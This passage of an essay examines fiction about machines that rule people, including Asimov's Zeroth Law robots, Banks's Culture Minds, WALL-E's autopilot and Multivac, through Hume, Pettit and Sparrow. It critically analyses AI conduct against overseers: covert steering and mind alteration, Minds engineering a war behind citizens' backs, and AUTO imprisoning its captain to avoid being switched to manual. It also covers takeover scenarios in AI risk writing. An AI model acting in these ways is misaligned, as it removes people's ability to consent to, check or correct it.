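People born into such a system never faced the original choice, but someone might argue that they accept the system by staying. In *Of the Original Contract*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume answered some of his contemporaries who made the same argument about kings. They believed that all government rests on the people's agreement, and that anyone who stays in a country has tacitly agreed. Hume replied that a poor labourer who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages can't really leave. He compared this argument to claiming that a man accepts a captain's authority by remaining on his ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he jumped off.

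Forster's underground city is very like that ship, especially after respirators are abolished. Vashti doesn't want to leave, but Hume argued that staying can imply consent only if people think the matter depends on their choice. He observed that most people get so used to obeying that they wonder about the origin of government no more than about gravity. Habit can keep a system like Vashti's going for centuries without anyone consenting to it, because people never consider the alternative.

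Hume also imagined people who, like silkworms, all died at once and left a new generation to replace them. The newcomers could choose their own form of government. Real generations overlap, so children grow up under rules that their parents already follow. The survivors of Alfvén's disaster are in nearly the same position as Hume's newcomers. They live for a long time without computers, know what happened to the last society, and could build something different, but they choose computers again. This is the best evidence in any of the three stories that people born later would agree to machine rule. But the survivors then make the computers independent of human beings, so their own descendants don't get the same choice.

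### What people agreed to, and what they got

| Handover | Did people know what they were agreeing to? | Could they refuse? | Could they change their minds? | Did those born later agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract: "With Folded Hands" | They saw the service, but not its limits | Yes at first, at a growing cost | No | Nobody asks them, and the Underhills' young son tries to run away |
| Public decisions: *The Tale of the Big Computer* | Yes for bookkeeping, no for government | Yes, in the early steps | Only while people could still do the work | Apparently once, after the disaster |
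| Habit: "The Machine Stops" | Perhaps the builders did | Perhaps the builders could | No, by Vashti's time | They never considered it |

Consent is usually real at the first step and missing by the last. People agree to a service, such as clean rooms or correct sums, and find later that they have given up authority along with the work. Asimov's public had a similar experience. It trusted Machines that must never harm a human being, and if Susan Calvin is right, it now has Machines that may. (A survey about handing decisions to AI can measure only the agreement people give at the start.)

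Aurora could probably have sent her humanoid away in the first week, but she loved it then. By the time she wanted to end the trial, she no longer had the right to.

### Do ordinary governments do any better?

Most real governments would fail these four questions too. Hume pointed out that in England's Revolution of 1688 a majority of seven hundred people settled the succession for nearly ten million, or fewer than one person in 14,000. The humanoids, by contrast, visit every house. Few citizens today could explain how their government works, hardly any have signed its constitution, and poor labourers still find it hard to emigrate.

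Hume called consent the best foundation a government could have, but a very rare one. He thought people had a duty to obey because society can't survive without magistrates. Klein (2026) reads him as saying that authority rests on convention, a practice people share without having met to agree on it, like using the word "cup" for a cup. On either view, Alfvén's computers have about as good a claim to rule as an eighteenth-century king, because they keep the peace and everyone is used to them.

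This is a good reply to the objection that machine rule is wrong simply because nobody agreed to it, but a weaker one to the objection that people can't change their minds. Voters in a working democracy never agreed to the system they were born into, but they can dismiss the government, and their children will be able to as well, which partly makes up for the original lack of consent.

A hereditary dictatorship offers nothing of the kind, but its subjects are still better off than Underhill, because even a dictator needs soldiers, clerks and farmers to turn up for work. Hume noticed that one man's strength could never hold down a multitude, and that the first chieftains had to rule mostly by persuasion. Alfvén's computers, however, run the food factories, repair themselves and build their own successors, so they would lose nothing if people stopped co-operating.

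Hume also described a usurper whose subjects obey him for ten or twelve years without protest, then welcome their old prince with joy when he returns. Their silence didn't mean that they had accepted the usurper. In Two Rivers, removing the rulers would no longer reveal what people had really thought of them. If the humanoids vanished, Underhill would celebrate, but Sledge, who spent decades trying to destroy them, would probably want them back.

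## Do the machines mean well, and could anyone tell?

A government that nobody agreed to might still be a good one, and few of the ruling machines in fiction are cruel. Even Williamson's humanoids, which ban kitchen knives and operate on unhappy people, are trying to protect people from harm, as their inventor wished. But a machine can mean well and still be wrong about what is good for people, and the people it rules may be unable to tell.

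Asimov returned to this problem late in his career in *Robots and Empire* (1985), where two robots work out the widened First Law for themselves and readers can follow their reasoning. In "The Evitable Conflict", that law was only Susan Calvin's guess about machines that nobody could inspect.

### How a bodyguard becomes a government

The First Law's ban on harm through inaction turns robots from protectors into rulers. Without it, a robot could stand still while a tractor ran over a child. Clarke points out that in Asimov's first robot story, Robbie snatches a little girl out of a tractor's way so fast that he knocks the breath out of her, because the tractor would do worse. Even in this story, a robot hurts someone for her own good, relying on his own estimate of the danger.

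After that, each step looks like more of the same duty. A robot that can see further ahead finds more harm to prevent. If it can't save everyone, it has to choose, and a character in a later story explains that robots "go by numbers" because judging people's talent or usefulness would take too long. Wars, famines and slumps harm the most people, and no robot can prevent them by protecting one person at a time. It needs the powers of a government, though it doesn't have to want power for its own sake.

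Asimov had already tried leaving out the First Law's clause about inaction. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), robots keep pulling people out of radiation too weak to hurt them, so the makers remove that clause from a few new models. One of these robots could drop a heavy weight towards a man, knowing it was quick enough to catch the weight, and then not catch it. The clause that pushes robots towards government also makes them safe to be near.

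In Asimov's *The Caves of Steel* (1954), the detective Elijah Baley remarks sourly that a robot must not hurt a human being unless it can prove that this is for that person's ultimate good. In Jacques Brécard's 1956 French translation, the robot must prove instead that the harm would benefit humanity in general. This change would allow a robot to hurt one person for the good of others.

### The Zeroth Law

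*Robots and Empire* follows Daneel, a robot who looks human, and Giskard, a metal one who can read and adjust people's minds. Only Daneel knows of this power. Before he died, Baley told Daneel to think of each life as one thread in a tapestry and not to let the loss of a thread upset him. Daneel eventually turns this advice into the Zeroth Law: a robot may not injure humanity or, by doing nothing, let humanity come to harm. The other three Laws now apply only where they don't conflict with it.

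Nobody programs this into him. The robots have noticed that roboticists can change what the Laws cover by redefining "human being" for a robot, and they wonder whether robots could alter the Laws too. The thought comes so close to breaking the First Law that the robot who voices it seizes up partway through the word "modify".

Vasilia Aliena, a roboticist, objects at once. She says anyone can see an injured man and understand what has happened to him, but asks, "Can you point to humanity?" Daneel later suggests that a mind-reading robot can, because it can sense the hum of mental activity from Earth's whole population.

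Giskard might learn from a hum that people exist, and perhaps what mood they are in, but not what would be best for them. Suppose one policy leads to 10 billion people who each score 6 out of 10 for well-being, and another leads to 8 billion who each score 7. The first policy has the higher total, 60 billion to 56 billion, but the second has the higher average. Somebody would still have to decide which result is better for humanity, because telepathy can't determine that.

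Giskard is the first to act on the new Law. Kelden Amadiro and his assistant, Levular Mandamus, plan to make the Earth's crust radioactive, and the robots have been trying to stop them. Giskard disables Amadiro by altering his brain. Mandamus then claims that he wanted the radiation to build up over many decades, and Giskard lets him go ahead, reasoning that people who have to leave Earth will settle the galaxy and regain their vigour. Afterwards Giskard wipes Mandamus's memory of doing it.

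Giskard, the first robot to serve humanity as a whole, lets a man ruin Earth without consulting its people. The strain of not knowing whether humanity will benefit destroys his brain, but he first passes his mental powers to Daneel. In Asimov's other novels, a Galactic Empire follows, much as Giskard hoped, though he could not have been sure of this when he acted. His death leaves the powers with Daneel, who can live with such uncertainty.

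Thousands of years later, in *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Daneel is still struggling with the Law. He says it was the answer in theory, but adds, "In practice, we could never decide."

### The robot behind the throne

In *Prelude to Foundation* (1988), the robot Daneel calls himself Eto Demerzel and serves as first minister to Cleon I, emperor of the galaxy. Hari Seldon, a young mathematician, presents a paper suggesting that a science he calls psychohistory might in theory predict the behaviour of whole societies. A journalist named Chetter Hummin warns Seldon that Demerzel is after him, and persuades him to flee and make the theory usable. Hummin, who turns out to be Demerzel, hopes to use psychohistory to work out which actions help humanity and which harm it, but he would still have to decide which result to prefer, even with a perfect forecast.

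Demerzel governs much of the Empire in practice, while Cleon holds the throne and doesn't know that his minister is a robot. In *Forward the Foundation* (1993), a rival publicly accuses Demerzel of being one, and he ends the rumour by laughing at it, much as Byerley once answered the same accusation by throwing a punch. Public approval of Demerzel is hard to interpret because he can influence minds and may have caused some of it.

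Apple's television series *Foundation*, which began in 2021, makes Demerzel a woman and gives her less freedom. Three clones of Cleon I, each a different age, share the throne. They know that she is a robot and believe that she serves them, but she steers the Empire and sometimes kills and replaces an emperor who strays from her plan. Cleon I implanted a chip that makes her protect his dynasty, so his instructions can still conflict with her benevolence.

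The third season introduces the Zeroth Law openly. Looper's *Foundation Season 3* quotes Demerzel as saying that the law would put humanity as a whole above "the fate of any one human". This is blunter than the version in the novels, because it specifies who may lose without mentioning harm. In the finale, the eldest emperor uses his knowledge of Demerzel's programming to kill her. He puts a baby clone in the path of a disintegrating beam, knowing that she will be forced to try to save him, and the beam destroys them both.

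He also wipes out the clones waiting to succeed him, and the season ends with two of Demerzel's fellow robots on Earth's moon (Eddy, 2026, *May the Light Never Dim*). This is still the latest season, and *Fundación temporada 4* (Hernández Luján, 2026) reports that the fourth will arrive in 2027.

### The Culture

Asimov's robots govern in secret, but the machines in the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks's books govern openly and let people leave. The Culture, the society they run, is fiction's strongest case for machine rule. Banks explained how it works in *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), an essay that K. MacLeod posted online at his request.

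The Culture has about thirty trillion people. Most live on Orbitals, artificial rings millions of kilometres across, and others on enormous starships. Artificial intelligences called Minds run nearly all of the Culture. People live for up to four centuries and work only if they enjoy it. Banks describes their status aboard a starship as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

The Minds have little reason to mistreat people. Machines too simple to be conscious do the dull work, so nobody needs to exploit human labour. Other AIs design each new Mind to want to live, to learn and to enjoy its own thinking, and Banks argues that such a Mind would hate a universe without variety. The Culture has no laws. A murderer is offered treatment, and a machine called a "slap-drone" follows them for life to prevent another killing.

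Any citizen of the Culture, human or machine, can propose a vote on anything, and everyone the result would affect can vote. Before the war with the Idirans, the Culture's ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority declared itself neutral, and many of its members never rejoined. They took their homes and machines with them, which is much better than having to leave with nothing.

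An individual who leaves the Culture for another civilisation has a harder time. They lose access to the Culture's technology, and Contact, the branch that deals with outsiders, makes sure they don't arrive with too great an advantage over the locals. Contact may also interfere later.

The votes also give people less power than they seem to. A machine such as the Hub, the AI at the centre of an Orbital, usually carries out the decision and monitors the result, while humans take turns as liaison officers. Banks says even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when guests suggest a detour. Jacobs (2009) notes that the Minds monitor all inhabitants to keep them content. People can tell the Minds to stop, and the Minds appear to comply, at least for a while.

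Banks tested his own utopia in *Excession* (1996). In *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, Fetlińska quotes the critic David Pattie's remark that the Minds play out the novel's main plot over the humans' heads. Several Minds believe that the Culture should have dealt long ago with the Affront, a species that enjoys cruelty. They doubt that the public would support an unprovoked war, so they help the Affront steal a fleet of stored Culture warships and tempt it into attacking. The only man living at the store, a recluse named Gestra Ishmethit, dies in the raid.

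The conspirators can arrange the facts that people will be voting on, so they don't need to rig a ballot. Other Minds become suspicious and investigate, but ordinary citizens have almost no part in uncovering the plot and rely on some Minds to protect them from others.

### Whose idea of the good?

Paternalism means overriding or steering people's choices for their own good. Clarke finds it throughout Asimov's later novels, where the robots adopt the Zeroth Law because they think they can handle its difficulties better than anyone else. The objection to paternalism is that the machine's idea of a good life replaces the person's own.

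The *Sleeper Service*, a ship in *Excession*, is paternalistic in a more affectionate way. For forty years it has looked after Dajeil Gelian, who suspended her pregnancy after a violent break with her lover, Byr Genar-Hofoen. The ship feels partly responsible for the break and thinks the two should meet. When other Minds need its help, it asks them to deliver Genar-Hofoen, and they send him off with a cover story about a secret mission.

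A defender could say that friends arrange reunions too, and that the ship knows Dajeil far better than most friends would. The Culture also imposes no single idea of the good. People can take drugs, change sex or risk their lives on mountains, and Genar-Hofoen would like to become a member of the Affront. This is a good answer to anyone who expects machine rule to resemble that of the humanoids, who forbid sweets and sharp objects.

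The ability to refuse is a weaker answer to hidden steering, since Genar-Hofoen can't refuse a plan he doesn't know about. A Mind that has arranged someone's surroundings since birth may also have shaped what that person wants. If so, the person's approval is weak evidence that the Mind chose well.

### A kind master is still a master

The philosopher Philip Pettit raises a different problem, which would remain even if the machine's idea of the good were perfect. On his account, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the party to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. A slave, for example, still has a master even if the master never gives an order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the word "domination" to *dominus*, the Latin for master.

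In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies this to machines. He starts from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow argues that people would still be pets even if their owners were kind. Power is compatible with freedom only if people can challenge a decision and stop it when the reasons don't convince them.

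Sparrow considers the reply that a friendly AI could carry out whatever people decided. He answers that people would still need some way to check it if it stopped doing so, and that a superintelligence could presumably defeat them. Another reply is that engineers could make it incapable of wanting to harm anyone. Sparrow doubts that they could, and warns that a fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from people's own idea of them. Demerzel's chip, for example, still protects Cleon's dynasty centuries after Cleon chose that aim.

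By this standard, even the Culture's citizens are not free. If a Hub ignored a vote, other Minds might force it to comply, but the citizens couldn't.

People also need things other than freedom from domination. A family facing famine might reasonably prefer a kind master who can feed them. On Pettit's argument they would lose that freedom, but it doesn't follow that they chose badly. A machine that strictly applied published rules might also leave less to anyone's whim than a human official who does favours for friends, though that would help only if people could change the rules.

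Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, prefers the old word "independency" for not depending on another's will, because "independence" suggests to him a self-sufficiency that nobody has. The distinction adds to the case against Susan Calvin's comparison of the Machines with the climate, because a drought has no will, so it can't be anyone's master. By the same reasoning, if Forster's Machine has no will, Vashti has no master either. She is still helpless, so domination can't be the only thing wrong with machine rule.

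### Lem's blind regulator

In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a study of future technology, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem argued that people might not know where a ruling machine was taking them, and that the machine might not know either.

Lem begins with the "black box", a device that turns inputs into useful outputs although nobody knows how it works inside. No single person understands every machine in an industrial society, but somebody understands each one, so society as a whole understands them all. Nobody would understand a complex enough black box. Lem compares this to jumping over a ditch, where the jumper's brain solves the problem even though the jumper couldn't write down the equations.

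Stafford Beer, a pioneer of applying such ideas to business, had proposed a steel mill with a brain of this kind and a board of owners above it for the most general decisions. Lem replies that the brain would still make moral decisions whenever it cut pay or laid off workers to keep the mill running well. It might also bankrupt every competitor and damage the whole economy. If it needed a manager's approval each time, it would no longer regulate itself. An obvious remedy is to put a larger black box in charge of all the others, and Lem works through what might happen.

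Suppose this ruler detects that the population is growing too fast to maintain the standard of living. It has data on a harmless chemical that lowers fertility, and the efficient solution is to add it to the drinking water secretly, since people who knew would drink from wells and rivers. But the designers have required the machine to publish its plans and have let a board of human advisers block them, so the board blocks this one.

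Later, the machine finds a statistical link between lower birth rates and a medicine that prevents tooth decay. The medicine changes a gene, but this reduces fertility only when combined with another change caused by a popular baldness treatment. The machine, which knows nothing about genes, reports the link to the board, whose scientists test the tooth medicine on animals. The animals aren't taking the baldness treatment, so the tests find no problem, and the machine encourages people to use the medicine.

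Lem gives no figures, but if each genetic change reaches 40 per cent of people, independently of the other, then 16 per cent have both. A trial of either drug alone would still find no effect on fertility. The board could test drugs in pairs, but 1,000 drugs make 499,500 pairs.

In Lem's example, nobody lies or breaks a rule, yet after a century prosperity might come with a short tail on every sixth child, or with a less intelligent population, because clever people are harder to regulate. Even a machine that started with society's goals could end up opposing them, since those goals change. Lem wanted people to use such machines to study society but make the decisions themselves.

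Human governments also do harm that nobody foresaw. Lem mentions thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. But those injuries were visible at birth, and doctors traced them to the drug within a few years. A slow fall in the birth rate would be harder to trace, because it has many possible causes and, in Lem's example, the machine would be working to keep the rate falling.

His machine is also cruder than a Mind, which would understand genetics and could explain the danger. That would prevent this particular accident, but people would then have to decide whether to believe the explanation. The Minds behind the war in *Excession* understand what they are doing and keep it secret.

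### What would count as evidence?

Present comfort is poor evidence that a machine is benevolent, because machines with very different motives would provide it. Suppose a benevolent machine would keep people comfortable 95 times in 100, and an indifferent one that wanted a quiet population would do so 90 times in 100. Someone who thought the two equally likely, and then saw that life was comfortable, should raise the chance of benevolence only from 50 to about 51 per cent. Lem's citizens are also comfortable, because their machine maintains a high standard of living.

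Better evidence would be behaviour that puts the machine at some disadvantage and that an indifferent or hostile one would avoid. It might comply after losing an important vote, or let a whole region leave with its equipment, as the Culture did with its neutral minority. It might publish its forecasts in advance, including the embarrassing ones, so that people could compare them with what happened. How it treats its opponents would also be better evidence than how it treats contented people who never get in its way.

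Banks suggests that people's ordinary choices can reveal how well the Culture treats them. Because people there can change sex easily, unfair treatment of one sex would lead more and more people to choose the other. If most people spent their lives drugged, that would suggest something was wrong with the alternatives. These signs are harder to fake than a survey because they reflect how people choose to live rather than what they tell the machine.

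Another clue is whether people dare to complain. Pettit's "eyeball test" is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects that people living under a superintelligence would try to please it, as pets do, in case it turned against them. It would be a bad sign if everyone praised the machine and nobody told rude jokes about it.

Judging whether the machine means well depends on evidence it hasn't altered. If it keeps the only records, it can change forecasts after the fact, and if it can adjust minds, it can remove complaints. People would need sources of evidence beyond its control, such as paper archives, scientists who can run their own tests, and neighbours under a different government.

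Even honest records can show only how the machine has behaved so far. Anyone who watched Giskard struggle to save the Earth would have had excellent evidence of his good intentions until he let Mandamus poison it.

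## Can anyone get out or take power back?

Characters in these stories who doubt their machines' good intentions, or who would rather govern themselves anyway, try to end the machines' rule with an off switch, sabotage or revolt. Whether they succeed depends mostly on what means of resistance the machines have left them. Occasionally, the machine leaves on its own.

### The captain finds the switch

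In the Pixar film *WALL-E* (2008), people have lived for 700 years on a starship called the *Axiom* because rubbish made the Earth uninhabitable. Robots do all the work. The passengers lie in hovering chairs with screens in front of their faces. Ghaffar (2022) points out in *The Rise and Fall of Robotic World* that anyone who falls out of a chair can't get back in alone. Captain McCrea has the title and the uniform, but the autopilot, AUTO, runs the ship. When McCrea first appears, he has slept through the morning announcements, and he grumbles that they are the one thing he gets to do.

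A robot probe comes back from Earth with a living plant, which is supposed to start the voyage home. AUTO tries to get rid of the plant without telling McCrea. When McCrea demands a reason, AUTO plays him a secret message from the head of Buy n Large, the company that built the ship. The executive, who died centuries ago, had decided the clean-up of Earth had failed, so he ordered the autopilots to take control of everything and never return. McCrea points to the plant as proof that the man was wrong, but AUTO replies that this is irrelevant.

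Ghaffar reads the film as a warning against giving robots full autonomy, and argues that humans take better care of each other than robots do. But a human gave this order, and the problem is that AUTO won't stop obeying it. AUTO is a very clear example of following instructions without benevolence. If the executive had put an expiry date on his order, or had let later captains cancel it, the passengers could have gone home as soon as plants grew again.

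AUTO locks McCrea in his quarters. McCrea tricks AUTO into coming down by pretending to have the plant with him, then grabs hold of the machine. Finally he stands up, which nobody aboard seems to have done for a very long time, and flips a switch on AUTO from automatic to manual.

This required five conditions. The switch had to survive 700 years in which AUTO could have had a robot disconnect it, and the ship still had to fly by hand. AUTO had to imprison Captain McCrea without killing him. McCrea had to know what the plant was for, which he learned from an old manual and from a ship's computer that answered his questions about Earth truthfully. He also needed somewhere to land. If each condition had an independent 80 per cent chance of lasting, all five would last only about one time in three.

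The passengers do not know how to farm when they step out, and McCrea tells the children they will grow pizza plants. They survive because they switched off only the robot that ruled them. The other robots come along and help, as the drawings under the closing credits show.

### A loose joint in Denver

Nobody in Asimov's "The Life and Times of Multivac" has a switch to turn off Multivac, the computer that looks after them. The story first appeared in *The New York Times Magazine* on 5 January 1975, according to its Fandom page. After a series of catastrophes, computers saved the survivors, improved their own designs and merged into a single Multivac. It now looks after five million people with the help of fifty million robots. In the text that Creative Computing reprinted, a man named Simon Hines has just tried to smash one of Multivac's outlets, though it has nearly a million others. Multivac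 tries him and takes away his work permits for two years.

The chief witness against Hines is Ronald Bakst, a man in his nineties who designs mathematical games. Bakst used to belong to the Congress, fourteen self-appointed men and women who meet to complain about Multivac. They now regard him as a traitor, and Noreen, his companion of five years, leaves him.

Bakst then asks Multivac to help him find a combination of genes that would make people more content to leave decisions to it. Multivac warns him that a human cell has six billion genes, each with about fifty variations, so just listing the combinations would take longer than the universe will last. (A cell has only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and six billion is closer to its number of DNA letters. But at fifty variations each, even 20,000 genes give a number of combinations about 34,000 digits long.) Bakst suggests a shortcut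 through the more likely combinations, and Multivac agrees to spend some time on it.

The request is a trap that works because Multivac is benevolent. Its ethics let nothing stand in the way of human happiness, and it believes people would be happiest if they accepted its rule, so it puts all its spare circuits into a problem that has no end. Over two months, small things begin to go wrong around the world. Calls drop, and the guard on a critical junction in Denver weakens. Multivac would still stop a stranger there, but it trusts Bakst, who testified against Hines. Bakst walks up to the junction while the Congress watches by video link, and pulls a joint apart. Multivac burns out, and Bakst says nobody can rebuild it.

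Bakst claims to have proved that any network has at least one point whose loss can overload everything else. That isn't true of networks in general, because engineers can leave spare capacity. If four cables share a load of 240 units and each can carry 100, the system survives the loss of one, because the other three carry 80 apiece. If the load has risen to 320, the three must carry nearly 107 each, so they fail too. Asimov has Bakst explain the distraction as a way past the guards, but it may also have created the weakness he needed by using up spare capacity.

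The plan was reckless because, as Noreen points out, Multivac might have solved the problem and made people's submission permanent. Bakst had supplied the idea himself, without consulting any of the people whose descendants it would have altered.

He tells the fourteen that he has given them their freedom, and they only stare at him. The story ends with his question, "Isn't that what you want?"

They may simply be in shock. Noreen had told Bakst earlier that people could run the robots, farms and factories without Multivac, "Well enough. Better, with practice." But Multivac had always let the Congress say whatever it liked, so its members had never had to find out whether they meant what they said. Nearly five million other people had not taken part in the discussion. McCrea could switch AUTO back on if the landing went badly, but Bakst has made a choice for everyone that no one can undo.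 The robots in the distance are still working when the story ends, and Asimov doesn't say whether they will obey anyone.

### The rebels and the orange drink

In Vonnegut's *Player Piano*, the crowd in the revolt turns out to want something different from what its leaders want, even though a revolt ought to avoid Bakst's problem because it needs a crowd that wants the same thing.

The rebels call themselves the Ghost Shirt Society, after the Native Americans who, in the years of their final defeat, wore shirts they believed would stop bullets. Their leader is Lasher, a minister who also trained as an anthropologist. They kidnap and drug the factory manager Paul Proteus and announce him as the head of their revolt against the machines. He is a figurehead, chosen because his late father's name is famous across the country.

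The police soon catch Paul and put him on trial, but rioting breaks out and a mob frees him. The Society had meant to destroy only some machines, but the people of Ilium wreck whatever they can reach, useful or not. Most of the country doesn't follow them, the army surrounds the town, and EPICAC goes on planning the economy from its cavern. The machines need no defenses of their own because soldiers and officials still protect them.

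As the leaders walk through the ruins, they find a cheerful crowd at the railway station around two men mending a vending machine that sells Orange-O, a drink hardly anyone likes. One of the men once repaired Paul's car with a piece cut from his own hatband. He was miserable then because nobody had any use for his skill, but now he is beaming. Paul supposes that the man is doing what he likes best, "replacing men like himself with machines". The crowd cheers when the machine dispenses Orange-O again, and the leaders give themselves up.

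The man at the vending machine isn't being foolish, although the scene is partly the bleak joke about human nature that it's usually taken to be. Vonnegut said in a 1973 interview that letting a little clicking box make all the decisions made perfect sense, but was too bad for the people who got their dignity from their jobs. The people of Homestead, where the displaced workers live, had never cared much who set the production targets for refrigerators. They had lost their jobs, and repairing a broken machine gives them work again.

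In *Player Piano*, skill therefore both helps and hinders an escape from machine rule. Unlike the people in Forster's cells, many people in Ilium could keep a town going without EPICAC, but they are also the most likely to build the next EPICAC. They could have used their skill to run simpler factories that employed everyone. That would have required deciding which machines to keep, and no one in the crowd is in a position to decide.

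### The Machine that left for people's own good

In John W. Campbell's "The Machine", published in *Astounding* in 1935 under the name Don A. Stuart, the people do nothing to free themselves. mporcius (2021), a blogger who reads old science-fiction magazines, retells the story and its two sequels. The Machine's builders, a race on a distant planet, ordered it to improve their lives. It took over their work and government, and after many generations they had forgotten how to do anything and were praying to it. It left so that they would have to learn again. In the 1950s it reached Earth and did the same for us.

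By the early twenty-second century, people on Earth lounge and play games. A few have taken up odd hobbies, such as growing food in soil. Tal Mason has built an aeroplane to a 1940s design and refined the fuel for it, though the Machine forbids him to fly it because it is too dangerous. Then the food dispensers, air cars and screens stop all over the world. The Machine announces that people are becoming ignorant and that it is going. It admits that many people will die, but says the human race will survive because some hobbyists know how to farm.

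Most people soon become savage, and some turn to cannibalism. Mason and a self-taught minority go north to an abandoned city, where they repair twentieth-century equipment, plant crops and fight off raiders.

The Machine is benevolent by its own standards, and it sincerely gives up power. But it doesn't consult the people of Earth about leaving, just as Asimov's robot Giskard doesn't consult them about the radiation. Both count the survival of humanity as success and accept an enormous number of deaths on the way. A slower departure would surely have killed fewer people. If the Machine had cut the food it supplied each year by two per cent of the original amount, people would have had fifty years to learn farming. The Machine might object that nobody learns to farm while the dispensers still work, but it had never tried a gradual cut, and it had itself forbidden one of the hobbies that kept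 useful skills alive.

It doesn't seem to have learned much from its first failure, either. It ruins a second people the same way, by doing too much for them, and then sets off to find a third.

The Machine's departure doesn't cure anyone for long, either. A few generations later, most of the savages in the warm south have died out. The descendants of Mason's settlers drift there, where they can pick food off the trees, and they stop working and thinking. They begin to worship the Machine's memory under the name "Gaht". According to mporcius, this ending overturns the triumph of the clever people that Campbell had been building up to. Campbell blames the decline partly on heredity, which is hard to believe over so few generations. He didn't need to, because a skill that nobody teaches can vanish in one lifetime, with or without a machine.

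The first sequel, "The Invaders", takes place 3,000 years after the Machine left. Aliens easily conquer the idle population and breed it for labour. In "Rebellion", set another 3,000 years later, a human official secretly breeds a line of independent people, and they drive the aliens out. He has to invent lying first, because no one in his society has ever deceived the masters.

In Asimov's "All the Troubles of the World", a machine wants to die and people prevent it. Multivac, worn out by carrying everyone's problems, manipulates a teenage boy into trying to destroy it. Officials stop him just in time, and they learn of Multivac's wish only afterwards, when one of them thinks to ask what it wants for itself.

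### What escape depends on

In these stories, whether people can get out or take power back depends on five conditions: surviving skills, a control that people can reach, a place outside the machine's rule, a shared wish to be free, and the machine's permission.

| Story | Surviving skill | Reachable control | Place outside | Shared wish | Machine's permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WALL-E* | Little, but helpful robots | Yes, a switch | Earth, once plants grow | The captain's, at first | No |
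| "The Life and Times of Multivac" | Untested | Yes, for someone it trusts | No | Doubtful | No |
| *Player Piano* | Plenty | Only the local factories | No | For work, more than for self-rule | No |
| Campbell's "The Machine" | A few hobbyists | No | An abandoned city | No | Yes |
| "The Machine Stops" | None underground | No | The surface | Kuno and perhaps a few others | It has none to give |
| "With Folded Hands" | Dying out | No, the humanoids guard it | No | The humanoids remove it by surgery | No |
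| "The Evitable Conflict" | A fair amount | No | No | Only the Society for Humanity | No |

People can get out if they have a control, a place outside or the machine's permission, but none of these keeps them out. Mason's settlers had the Machine's permission and a city of their own, and their descendants still ended up on their knees. The survivors in Alfvén's *The Tale of the Big Computer* were free of computers for a long time and then put them back in charge. To stay out, people have to keep practising the work that the machine used to do, and enough of them have to keep thinking it is worth the trouble.

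Of the conditions for taking power back, skill is the one to worry about earliest, because people lose it while everything is going well. A population needs far longer to learn to feed itself than a captain needs to find a switch. This somewhat complicates the usual advice to keep a way of turning the machine off. If five million people can no longer run a farm, they dare not use even a working switch, so the machine doesn't need to guard it.

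Whether people want to be free is harder to judge from outside. Kuno did, and he said he found the Homeless. In Asimov's world economy, people who want to be free tend to lose the positions where others might hear them.

### Why writers leave a door open

Stories are not a fair sample of ruled societies. A plot needs somebody who acts and a moment when things change, and escape supplies both. A novelist who imagined a hundred such societies, only one of which had a weakness people could exploit, would probably write about that one.

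Asimov acknowledged this kind of simplification in his introduction to "The Life and Times of Multivac", where he explained that arguing about man and machine in present-day terms brings in too many emotions and side issues. So he moved the argument centuries ahead, to a world where "the problem is stark and simple", with very few people and one enormously powerful machine. This makes the question clearer but also easier to answer, because a single machine can have a single fatal joint. If effective authority lay with thousands of separate programs in banks, ministries and power stations, Bakst could not have ended machine rule by breaking one joint.

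The same need explains why the decisive act is so often physical. McCrea flips a switch, Bakst yanks a connection, and Levin's hero Chip blows up a computer under a mountain. Most ruled populations would benefit more from retraining their clerks over thirty years and moving decisions back to human offices one at a time, but that would be hard to make into an exciting film.

Writers who leave the reader under the machines' rule need a different turning point. In "The Evitable Conflict", it comes when Byerley realizes, by the end of an evening with Calvin, that nothing can happen to the Machines. According to Taylor and Dorin, S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929) treats the machines' takeover as the inevitable next stage of evolution. Wright's machines design their own offspring and, like Alfvén's computers, no longer need people to service them.

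Williamson's novel *The Humanoids* (1949) gives the humanoids' subjects a second chance. Rebels with psychic powers try to change the Prime Directive, and for much of the book they seem likely to succeed, but the humanoids win. They alter the hero's mind, and he ends the novel content with their service.

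## Which AI scenarios drew on these stories?

An AI risk scenario doesn't need a hero or an escape, so its writer can borrow the middle of a story without its ending. Several writers have done this and named the story they used. Others describe much the same future without mentioning fiction, and it is hard to tell whether they borrowed anything.

The evidence that a scenario drew on a story is strong when the text that sets out the scenario names the story. It is weaker when the author has named the story only elsewhere, since people know many stories they never use. It is weakest when the scenario and the story are merely alike. Even a named story may have contributed little, because an author can work out an argument first and add a familiar film later to help readers picture it.

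### Turing's sentence about *Erewhon*

The earliest clear case is Alan Turing's 1951 talk "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". Turing argued that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and he compared this to the takeover mentioned in Butler's *Erewhon*.

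Turing took Butler's conclusion and gave different reasons for it. The argument in the *Erewhon* treatise depends on competition between people and doesn't require the machines to be intelligent, whereas Turing's depends on the machines being cleverer than their makers.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger, describes autonomous companies that outcompete every human institution. Once these companies can keep an economy going without people, people have nothing to trade with them and so no way to influence them. Critch and Krueger credit Turing's talk with the argument that such machines could become unstoppable, though Turing said nothing there about companies or trade. Their scenario is closer to Butler than to Turing. Butler's idea may have reached them through Turing, or they may have taken the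 idea of competition from economics and cited Turing only for the takeover.

### Russell on people with nothing to do

Stuart Russell did the most to bring these stories into the study of AI risk. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he warns of enfeeblement and compares the people of the future to passengers on an endless cruise, like those in *WALL-E*. In a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he used "The Machine Stops" to explain the same danger, calling the story "a pretty good exploration of this".

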